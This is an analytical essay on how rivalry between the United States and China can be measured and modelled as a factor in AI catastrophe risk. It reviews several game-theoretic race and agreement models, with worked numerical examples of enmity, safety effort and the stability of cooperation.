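# Geopolitical competition as a measured variable in AI risk assessment

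## Rivalry between states as a quantity in AI risk estimates

Researchers include geopolitical competition as a variable in AI risk assessment when they ask how much the chance of a catastrophe depends on the way powerful states treat one another. These states are mainly the United States and China. The United States produced 64.5 percent of the 2024 AI models that the research organisation Epoch counts as notable, and China produced 24.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An analyst who thinks that competition between the two makes a catastrophe more likely has to estimate the size of the increase, which could be one percentage point or a doubling of the risk.

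Verbal grades do not measure how much rivalry between states adds to AI risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four courses that AI development could take and grades each as low, mid or high on several dangers. The grades are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects catastrophe on the present course. For loss of control over AI, they give a "high" both to a US government project that races to build powerful AI before its rivals and to a world in which private companies carry on with little government intervention. They give a "low" to an internationally enforced halt. The grades suggest that halting is safer than racing, but a reader cannot tell whether a race between governments adds to the danger that a race between companies already poses, because both get the same grade.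 Barnett and Scher list measuring the US lead among their most important open questions.

### Two paths from rivalry to catastrophe

The catastrophe probability is the chance that AI development ends in a disaster that harms all parties, over a stated period or in a stated model. Rivalry can raise it by lowering safety effort, meaning the time, money and caution that developers and states put into making AI less dangerous. Another three months of testing delays a system by three months, and a government that fears a rival will be reluctant to let its companies accept the delay. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would shorten the time for learning to control such systems and draw resources away from that work. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks,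 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more cautiously that countries may face a trade-off between advancing AI and adopting safety measures that slow it, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures. On this account, a state's safety effort depends on its beliefs about its rival, which may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks US-associated actors have constructed almost all of the story of such a race. A false belief in a race could reduce safety effort as much as a true one, so an analyst who looked only at what Chinese laboratories are doing would miss part of the pressure on American ones.

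Competitive pressure does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring down civilisation, lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. A general who wants AI in a weapon, for example, also wants to be able to control it. The analysis also treats any effect of competition on testing, safety margins or release dates as something researchers have to establish in each setting. This seems right, and it rules out applying a single figure across settings.

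Rivalry can also raise the probability of catastrophe by reducing coordination capacity, the ability of rival states to reach, verify and keep an agreement that limits a shared danger. The United States and China would both be safer if they agreed to slow down, or to test every large model before release, but hostility makes such an agreement harder to reach. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research more difficult.

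States can fail to reach an agreement for reasons other than hostility. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes weak international pledges to great-power rivalry. Its example is the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7, a group of rich democracies, kept reports on model risks voluntary so that no country would hold back its own AI industry. But the G7 countries are friends, so the example shows economic competition weakening an agreement at least as clearly as it shows hostility doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions ordinary drawbacks of coordination, such as lost sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments and long negotiations. Rivals, meanwhile, can share an interest in some kinds of cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda drawn up by scientists from several regions, lists certain verification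 mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as examples. Analysts therefore need to measure coordination capacity separately rather than infer it from a hostility score.

The two paths compound each other, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the catastrophe probability is 20 percent without an agreement and 5 percent with one, and that two friendly states have a 40 percent chance of making an agreement that holds. The overall probability is

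0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%.

Now suppose that rivalry cuts safety effort, so that the risk without an agreement rises to 25 percent, and that it also cuts the chance of an agreement to 10 percent. The overall probability becomes

0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 5% = 23%.

Lower safety effort alone would have added 3 percentage points, and the smaller chance of an agreement alone would have added 4.5. Together they add 9, because an agreement reduces risk by more when the race it replaces is more dangerous. If the risk under an agreement stays the same, as it does in this example, an analyst who estimates the two effects separately and adds them will underestimate the total.

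AI may also increase rivalry between states. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which an AI race heightens tension between states and the tension leads to war. A correlation between hostility and racing therefore doesn't show which caused the other. Hostility can also raise the risk of war while lowering the risk of loss of control. Barnett and Scher consider a world in which states hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage. They rate the risk of loss of control there as "mid", lower than in a lightly regulated world, and the risk of war as "high", above that in the lightly regulated world. A figure for rivalry is therefore meaningful only in an estimate that specifies which catastrophe it covers.

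### Hostility, relative position and the prize for arriving first

People use the word "competition" for several conditions that can change independently. Hostility is how much each state would suffer from, or resent, the other's success. Relative position, which in AI is called the capability gap, is how far the leading state's systems are ahead of the follower's in test scores, months or resources. The first-mover advantage is how much more a state gains by reaching a powerful AI system first than by reaching it second.

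The pressure to race depends on both how hostile a rival state is and how close it is in AI capability. If a British company were exactly as far behind the best American laboratory as the best Chinese company is, the gap and the prize would be the same, but without the hostility, American officials would worry little about a British success. If they had concerns about the British system's safety, they could probably arrange to inspect it. North Korea, like China, has hostile relations with the United States, but it is so far behind in AI that no American laboratory has reason to skip a test on its account. A high hostility score for North Korea would be correct but would be almost useless for estimating the pressure to race.

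An analyst can isolate the first-mover advantage by holding the United States and China constant and varying only what the winner gains. The country that comes second in a race to build a better office assistant still has a useful product to sell, but second place in a race for lasting military dominance may be worth nothing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a division of this kind between people who expect superintelligence and people who see a "standard" technological race for relatively ordinary strategic and economic reasons. It also cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern that such disagreement undermines international agreements, whichever side is right.

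Nobody can observe this prize in advance. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which asserts an extreme first-mover advantage. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other analysts' view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. Leaders' beliefs about the size of the prize matter more than its true size for predicting how states behave, but an analyst needs the true size to predict what happens after somebody wins.

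*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical treatment, kept these conditions separate. It modelled teams competing to build the first AI, with one quantity for the hostility between them, called enmity, and another for the top team's lead over the runner-up. It assumed throughout that finishing first brings a large advantage. Later users of such a model may vary the enmity and forget how much the results depend on that assumption.

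Recent events show why a single score for "competition" would mislead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips while the two presidents agreed to keep humans in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments were also preparing a dialogue on AI's dangers. Chip restrictions may both lengthen the American lead and increase hostility, and talks may improve coordination without changing the lead. An analyst using a single score would have to decide whether these events were good or bad overall, whereas separate measures of the lead, hostility and coordination would record each effect.

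### Rivalry between states and rivalry between companies

If China had no AI industry, American companies would still compete with one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this commercial rivalry can erode safety. When one company reduces its testing to release a product sooner, the others feel pressure to do the same. All of them end up spending less on safety than they would prefer, while their competitive positions stay roughly the same. Almost the same description would fit states, which makes it easy to count the two kinds of rivalry as one.

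*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, a series of questionnaires meant to bring a panel towards consensus. Its category "competitive dynamics" covers AI developers "or state-like actors" competing in a race. The panel's rating of that category is therefore not a measure of US–China rivalry alone, and the danger may come mostly from a handful of companies. One anonymous panellist distinguished the two, saying that industry could ease its own race with a little coordination but that this was less certain at the international level.

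Whether the rivals are companies or states affects the remedy as well as the measurement. A government can require every company under its jurisdiction to run the same tests, so that none falls behind by being careful. No authority can impose the same tests on the United States and China, and Rendall and colleagues therefore consider races to the bottom much harder to control between states than within one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the pressures on companies and on countries separately.

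The analyst therefore wants to subtract the probability of catastrophe under commercial rivalry alone from the probability under both kinds of rivalry. This difference is hard to isolate because each kind of rivalry feeds the other. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. If fear of China stops a testing law, and a company then releases a model after a hurried test to beat another American company, the immediate cause is commercial but the underlying cause is geopolitical. Studying only the company's motives would understate the effect of geopolitical rivalry, while blaming every hurried release on China would overstate it, because some of the rush would have happened anyway.

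### From rivalry to numbers

The answer to the analyst's question is a *conditional probability*, the chance of one thing given another. An example is the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 given that the United States and China are hostile and closely matched. Subtracting the chance given friendly relations gives the effect of hostility if nothing else differs between the two situations, but other things may well differ. For example, very fast progress in AI could frighten states into hostility and also make the technology more dangerous. The two probabilities would then differ even if hostility itself did no harm.

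Game models are one source of such figures. Each contains *parameters*, inputs that the model needs even if nobody has measured them, such as the size of the leader's advantage at the start of a race. The modeller then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If two states both skip safety tests and either would lose by testing alone, skipping is an equilibrium, even if both would prefer that both tested. A researcher can use a game model to work out how a given level of hostility would affect safety effort or the prospects of an agreement if the other parameters had certain values, but those values have to come from outside the model.

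One way to set a model's parameters is *calibration*, which means choosing values that make the model's results match chosen targets. A modeller might adjust the strength of hostility until the model yields the 10 percent risk that a panel of experts gave. The model would not then be independent evidence for the 10 percent, but it could still help estimate how the risk changes when something else does, or how long an agreement between rivals might last.

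The alternative is to observe rivalry. Since nobody can see hostility directly, researchers use an *indicator*, something they can count or score that stands for it, such as the share of United Nations votes on which two states disagree. The difficulty is *validity*, whether the indicator measures what it is meant to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example from AI testing, noting that models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, and their scores then overstate their ability. A ten-point gap between an American and a Chinese model on such a test might partly reflect how much each model relies on shortcuts.

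Researchers can use news reports, diplomatic texts and votes to estimate how hostile two states are and whether relations are getting worse, and can compare AI systems, chips and spending to estimate how far apart they are in AI. These indicators do not show what governments and companies do under pressure, so researchers also use war games, experiments in which people choose between speed and safety, and the record of how laboratories have behaved. Past agreements provide evidence on whether hostile states can limit a shared danger and keep to the limits. Surveys and forecasts record informed people's estimates of rivalry's total effect on AI risk, including the parts that nobody has measured, but these estimates cannot be checked against past cases because an AI catastrophe of the kind they concern has never happened.

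## Game models in which hostility lowers safety

In most game models of technology races, hostility lowers safety effort through a parameter called *enmity*, written e. Enmity measures how much worse off a player is when a rival succeeds safely than when the player does, from 0 (the player does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (the rival's success is as bad as a disaster). A player with an enmity of 0.1 would accept up to a 10 percent risk of disaster to succeed in the rival's place.

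### The race to build the first AI

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues modeled how enmity affects safety in a simple race (published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity, and 0 if there is a disaster.

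The number μ sets how much ability counts compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, the best team's lead is usually too large for a rival to close by dropping every precaution, which adds at most 1 to the rival's score. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, describes μ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

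Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival, because it gets s instead of s(1 − e), so its expected gain is εse/μ. On the other side, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. This matters to the team only if it wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety further when the gain and the loss are equal:

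se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en. When μ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety and the probability is 0.

With two teams and μ = 0.5, the risk is 75 percent at an enmity of 1, 50 percent at 0.5 and zero at 0.25. At an enmity of 1, each team has an expected utility of only 0.125, because it has a 50 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 25 percent chance that its AI works. Each team's expected utility would rise to 0.5 if both were completely safe, but a team that became safe on its own would lose more often.

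Adding teams also raises the risk in this version of the model. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 80 percent with five teams and 50 percent with two. If two hostile governments absorbed five competing companies, the number of teams would fall to two, but enmity might rise to 1, and the risk would be 75 percent. With these invented values, a race between governments is about as dangerous as the commercial race, because having fewer competitors offsets the greater hostility.

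### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows its own capability x, but not its rivals', chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams, which have less chance of winning, are therefore less careful. If the maximum possible capability, μ, is below en − e + 1, the overall probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

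If every team's capability is public, only the best team's lead over the second, Δ, matters. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s, so the most it can expect from winning is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is enmity. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety at most at Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. At that maximum, a leader with a lead of 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk of disaster if enmity is 1 and a 60 percent risk if enmity is 0.25.

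Averaging over all possible leads gives a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is larger, the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) is added to this expression. For two teams and μ = 0.5, the three situations compare as follows.

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
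| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's strength, because each then has an even chance of winning, and so an even chance of suffering if it drops a precaution. A team that knows it is weak drops most of its precautions, because they protect it only if it wins, and it will probably lose whatever it does. A slightly stronger team then has to drop some of its own to stay ahead, and so does each stronger team in turn. With an enmity of 0.25, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of only 0.4.

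Public knowledge of the teams' positions reduces the pressure to cut safety when one team is far ahead, because the others can see that they have lost. It increases the pressure when two teams are close, because each knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. At an enmity of 0.25, the leader can be completely safe if its lead is at least 0.25, but only a quarter of races produce such a lead.

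The table also shows that no single figure can describe the effect of hostility, because it depends on what the teams know. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.25 removes 75 percentage points of risk when the teams know nothing, about 42 when they know everything and only 10 when each knows just its own capability. The effect also depends on μ. If μ is 2 and the two teams know nothing, the risk is zero at every level of enmity from 0 to 1. American and Chinese laboratories test their own models and see some of their rivals' published results, so they fall somewhere between the last two columns.

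### Races that the better competitor can lose

In the race just described, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Their article appeared online in 2023 and in the 2024 volume of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They keep the same payoffs, with two states instead of n teams, and call capability minus safety a state's performance, k. The probability that state 1 wins is

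exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)).

The parameter m is the race's *decisiveness*. At m = 0 the winner is chosen at random, and as m grows without limit the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99 percent chance when m is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works.

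More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous. If dropping a precaution barely improves a state's odds of winning, the state has little reason to drop it. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know nothing about capabilities or know only their own, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck.

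Luck also affects whether making capabilities public raises or lowers the risk. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, making them public was more dangerous than keeping them private when m was above 6, and safer below that. As a race becomes less decisive, two states that can see they are close quickly regain their caution, whereas a state that knows only that it is weak keeps taking risks. Even for a perfectly decisive race, the formulas with the same μ and enmity put the risk at about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private. Unless the decisiveness of the race is known, these models therefore give only weak support to advice to keep AI capabilities secret or to publish them.

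Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster, and their precautions count equally. Each state's caution slows only itself, but its rival shares the benefit. In the example with μ = 0.5, an enmity of 1 and no information, the risk in a perfectly decisive race is then 87.5 percent, compared with 75 percent when only the winner can cause a disaster. This version seems closer to AI, where a laboratory in second place can also release a dangerous system.

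The paper's historical cases offer some support for the model. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the model's prediction that a state which privately believes it is behind will take risks. States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and most do not try to catch up.

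But Emery-Xu and colleagues classified the cases knowing how they turned out, and the outcomes may have other explanations. For instance, they argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive between 1939 and 1942, as estimates of the uranium required became more precise, and that American scientists grew more secretive and less cautious as a result. But the United States also entered the war in those years, which presumably increased its enmity towards Germany, so the effects of enmity and decisiveness can't be separated in this case.

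### Races in which states can wait

A government can also keep a new system in the laboratory until its scientists understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this choice. Two states each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Each then decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version a state can build gives it a better chance of winning than a weaker one, but is also more likely to cause a disaster, because the state has had less time to study it. At level 3 the danger disappears. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1. These payoffs are the earlier utilities minus 1.

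Some versions of this race have several equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk of disaster. They find that more enmity never lowers the risk in that equilibrium. Under the model's payoffs, enmity makes losing worse but doesn't change how bad a disaster is, so raising it can only increase the incentive to deploy early.

However, more enmity can leave the risk unchanged. Under the conditions that Stafford and colleagues analyse most closely, both states wait for full knowledge unless enmity, multiplied by the chance that a basic version of the technology ends the race, exceeds twice the disaster risk of deploying a version that the state understands well. If that chance is 13 percent and the disaster risk is 1 percent, neither state deploys early until enmity passes about 0.15. A rise from 0.05 to 0.12 would then have no effect, while a rise from 0.12 to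 0.2 would make a safe race dangerous. Equal increases in enmity therefore do not always add equal amounts of risk.

Hostility also determines whether a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. When enmity is moderate, a state that is behind waits, because its best version of the technology is too risky to be worth deploying. It becomes dangerous only when it catches up and has a better chance of winning. When enmity is high and even the basic technology has a fair chance of success, the state that is behind deploys its best version despite barely understanding it. If it caught up, it could deploy something just as powerful with less risk, so the danger falls as the gap closes.

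This conflicts with the earlier result for public information, in which a smaller lead always makes the leader less safe. In that model the follower never wins, so it never causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues let either state deploy first, so a desperate follower can cause one too. An analyst who measures the gap between American and Chinese AI therefore cannot tell whether the race is becoming safer without also knowing how hostile the two countries are and how useful the follower's present systems would be. Stafford and colleagues note that outside powers might in theory reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up or the leader pull away, but think that reducing hostility may well work better.

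In the model by Stafford and colleagues, making a technology safer can raise the risk of disaster. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they never do so before one of them has full knowledge. Safety research that cut the risk of an attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the overall danger, because the states would start making attempts they had previously avoided. Stafford and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with fully autonomous weapons if partial improvements persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to use.

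Such *risk compensation* is less likely between bitter enemies. When Stafford and colleagues double enmity to 0.6, the states are willing to use even more dangerous versions, so making those versions safer is more likely to simply reduce risk. In this respect, the case for sharing safety research with a rival is stronger when relations are bad, although governments are then least inclined to share it.

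### A race without enmity, and one with nothing else

Competitors can also cut corners without minding who else succeeds. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes no enmity term. The first player to finish takes a prize, and players who finish together divide it. Some players always take precautions, some never do, and some start carefully and then copy their opponent's previous move. Players imitate those who do well, so successful strategies spread.

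Suppose the prize is close, and reckless players work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones but lose their winnings to a disaster with probability p. Two reckless players earn more per round on average than two careful ones only if 1.5(1 − p) is greater than 1, so p must be below one third. At any higher risk, both players would be better off if both were careful.

Carefulness spreads, however, only when the risk of disaster, p, is above 78 percent. A reckless player takes the whole prize from a careful opponent, and two players who behave alike split it equally. Averaged over the two kinds of opponent, a reckless player's share is therefore three times a careful player's, before accounting for speed and disaster. At a disaster risk of 75 percent, reckless players made up 81 percent of the population in the long run. Copying an opponent's behaviour did not help, because one careful round was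 enough to lose the race.

If the prize is very distant, the gains from each round of development matter more than the prize, and players who retaliate can limit recklessness even when monitoring is poor. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could itself speed up the race and reduce precautions.

In this calculation, reckless players lose their own winnings in a disaster and harm nobody else, so the 33 percent is not a level of risk that a society should accept. The model is more useful as a description of commercial rivalry. It shows that a large, near prize can produce most of the behaviour that people attribute to hostility between states.

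In a short passage of *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a long paper on the cost of checking AI's work, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) define a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. They call ψ the *rivalry coefficient* and require only that it be above zero. They also assume that work on alignment, which keeps AI systems to human intentions, slows the growth of capability. They conclude that both states will reduce alignment work to the minimum. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint.

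A state that pauses loses some of its own capability, and therefore security, even if ψ is zero, because the equation has no term for disaster. When both states race, the result depends on ψ. If each gains 10 points of capability, each becomes 5 points more secure when ψ is 0.5 and 5 points less secure when ψ is 1.5. The states' own measure of security therefore produces a prisoner's dilemma only when ψ is above 1. Below that, any harm from racing has to come from the danger of AI itself, which the measure leaves out.

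The parameter ψ cannot be converted into enmity (e), because e compares a rival's success with a disaster, while ψ compares a rival's capability with one's own. A government could care a great deal about being ahead of China and still regard a Chinese victory as far better than a catastrophe, which would give it a high ψ and a low e.

### One enmity, costly safety and a ceiling of 1

The three models that use enmity give every player in a race the same amount of it. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmities as a possible refinement, and their analysis of the public-information case shows why these would matter. The leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e because at that level the follower stops trying to overtake, so e is the follower's enmity. If the United States leads and everyone knows by how much, American safety depends on how badly China would take an American success, and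 American enmity toward China has no effect. An indicator that gives a pair of states a single hostility score does not measure the follower's enmity separately.

In all five models, precautions also slow teams down. This assumption is plausible for a test that delays a release, but less so for work that makes a system more reliable and therefore more useful. If a unit of safety took only half a unit off a team's score, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. In the example with no information and an enmity of 1, the risk would fall from 75 to 50 percent with no change in hostility. The more recent *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats safety as reducing capability, and it gives governments only two options, to pause completely or to race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

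Because the simple race treats s purely as a choice, it also leaves out the time that racing takes away from safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that researchers lose this time at every level of capability. If so, even a laboratory that ran every test it had would be running worse tests, so the model may understate the danger. Stafford and colleagues come closer to capturing this effect by letting knowledge grow over time, but they fix its growth rate.

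The models cap enmity at 1, which excludes players who would prefer a shared disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues place such players outside the scope of their paper, and Stafford and colleagues call the cap an important condition for their results. The cap seems reasonable for most governments, which would prefer a world dominated by a rival to no world at all. A government with an enmity above 1 might sabotage its rival's safeguards, a move these models do not include. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that in very decisive races, risk rises steeply while enmity is still low. In such races, distinguishing an enmity of 0.1 from one of 0.3 may matter more than distinguishing 0.8 from 1.

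None of these papers estimates enmity from data. Armstrong and colleagues draw their curves for values of 0.5 and 1, Stafford and colleagues use 0.3 and 0.6 for their main example, and Emery-Xu and colleagues use 0.9 in their main simulation. These values are illustrative, so the percentages the models produce are not forecasts. The historical cases describe hostile states but give no figure for how hostile they were. The models can support claims about direction, such as that more enmity does not make a race safer, and about which conditions make hostility matter more.

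Estimating enmity would also require more than a measure of hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because the technology would greatly strengthen whoever gets it. Bitter enemies developing a slightly better fighter jet have little reason to take large risks, so their enmity in this sense is low. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has a separate parameter for the first-mover advantage.

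The most direct way to measure enmity would be to ask officials what risk of disaster they would accept to prevent a rival from succeeding first. A truthful answer of 10 percent would mean an enmity of 0.1. For two teams and μ = 0.5, the simple race would then give a disaster probability of zero if neither team knew either team's capability, 19 percent if both knew both capabilities, and 70 percent if each knew only its own.

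## Game models of whether rival states would agree to slow down

If racing makes two states less safe, they could agree to slow down, but the agreement will last only if neither gains by cheating. Rivalry affects how much a state would gain by cheating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, reduces the problem to a single inequality.

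In the model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. One of them is certain to build it first and receives A, while the other receives B, so the first-mover advantage is A − B. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If at least one country accelerates, each country loses c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

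Suppose China keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, the United States would raise its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it would also pay c. It therefore gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If China accelerates, the United States loses c whatever it does, so it always gains by accelerating too. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when the inequality holds. Each loses c if both accelerate, but neither could rely on the other's bare promise to slow down.

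When c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), each country prefers the baseline pace if the other keeps to it, and accelerates only if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and other writers call it a *trust dilemma*. Joint restraint and joint racing are then both equilibria, so an agreement can hold without punishments as long as each side believes the other will keep it.

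### How a change in rivalry changes the game

An example shows how rivalry alone can turn one game into the other. Let B = A(1 − e), where e measures rivalry: second place is worth as much as first if e is 0, and nothing if e is 1. Let A be 10, x be 0.2 and c be 1.5. All the numbers are invented, and only e differs between the two columns of payoffs.

| | Rivalry of 0.2 | Rivalry of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
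| Both hold back | 9 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 8.1 for the racer, 6.9 for the other | 6.9 for the racer, 2.1 for the other |
| Both race | 7.5 each | 4.5 each |
| Type of game | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |

At a rivalry of 0.2, a state that races alone gets 8.1 instead of 9, so it has no reason to break an agreement that its rival is keeping. At 0.8, it gets 6.9 instead of 6, so it has a reason to break the agreement. Racing is just as dangerous at 0.8, but coming second is now bad enough to outweigh the danger. With these values, the game changes type at a rivalry of 0.5.

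Rivalry also makes agreement harder while the game is still a trust dilemma. In that game, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 40 percent at a rivalry of 0.2 and 80 percent at 0.4, and the game is a trust dilemma at both levels. Hostile states also usually trust each other less, so rivalry probably makes the threshold harder to reach as well as higher.

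Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries agree about the payoffs and the danger. If the United States put the harm from racing at 1.5 and China put it at 0.3, China would race even at a rivalry level of 0.2, and the United States would race too if it knew this. Agreeing about the danger may therefore matter as much as improving relations.

### When the choice comes round again

Governments can change their AI policies every year, so Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version. In each round, the countries choose a pace, and AGI fails to arrive with probability p. Until it arrives, they earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. The return per round is G if both hold back, H if both accelerate, and L for a country that accelerates alone.

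If each country has to commit to one pace until AGI arrives, joint restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < G − L.

In a prisoner's dilemma the left side is positive, so restraint lasts only if it is also the more profitable policy in the meantime.

Countries that can react to each other have more options. Under a *grim trigger* strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Neither gains by being the first to break the agreement if

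c + (p/(1 − p))(G − H) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(L − H).

The left side contains the danger that the countries avoid and the extra interim returns from lasting restraint. The right side contains the value of a head start if AGI arrives in the same round as the cheating, and an adjustment for what cheating earns in that round if AGI does not arrive.

When pace does not affect interim returns, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). In the invented example, this holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 percent at a rivalry of 0.8, or below 50 percent at the maximum rivalry of 1. When the condition holds, two states in a prisoner's dilemma could keep an agreement for a long time, because a state that broke it would gain a head start of only one round and then face a dangerous race.

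This is more hopeful than the single-choice version, but the threat of retaliation works only if the other side notices the breach. A "round" is the time a state can cheat before its rival responds, so slow detection makes each round longer and AGI more likely to arrive within it. The model fixes the chance of AGI per round, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this chance might rise as knowledge builds up. An agreement that held while AGI was remote could then fail as AGI came close. States that expected this might break the agreement earlier.

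### Four outcomes when governments can race or pause

In the RAND model, a state that expects its rival to race never holds back, because a second racer adds nothing to the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, assumes instead that only the winner's precautions determine whether there is a catastrophe. Under that assumption, a state that pauses while its rival races makes the outcome safer if it still wins, and this can be reason enough to pause alone.

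In the model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. W, the winner's advantage, ranges from 0 to 1, while C, the harm from uncontrolled AI, has no upper limit. Pausing removes the risk of catastrophe, but a state that races and wins runs a 15 percent risk. That figure is a judgement drawn from surveys. In one of them, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

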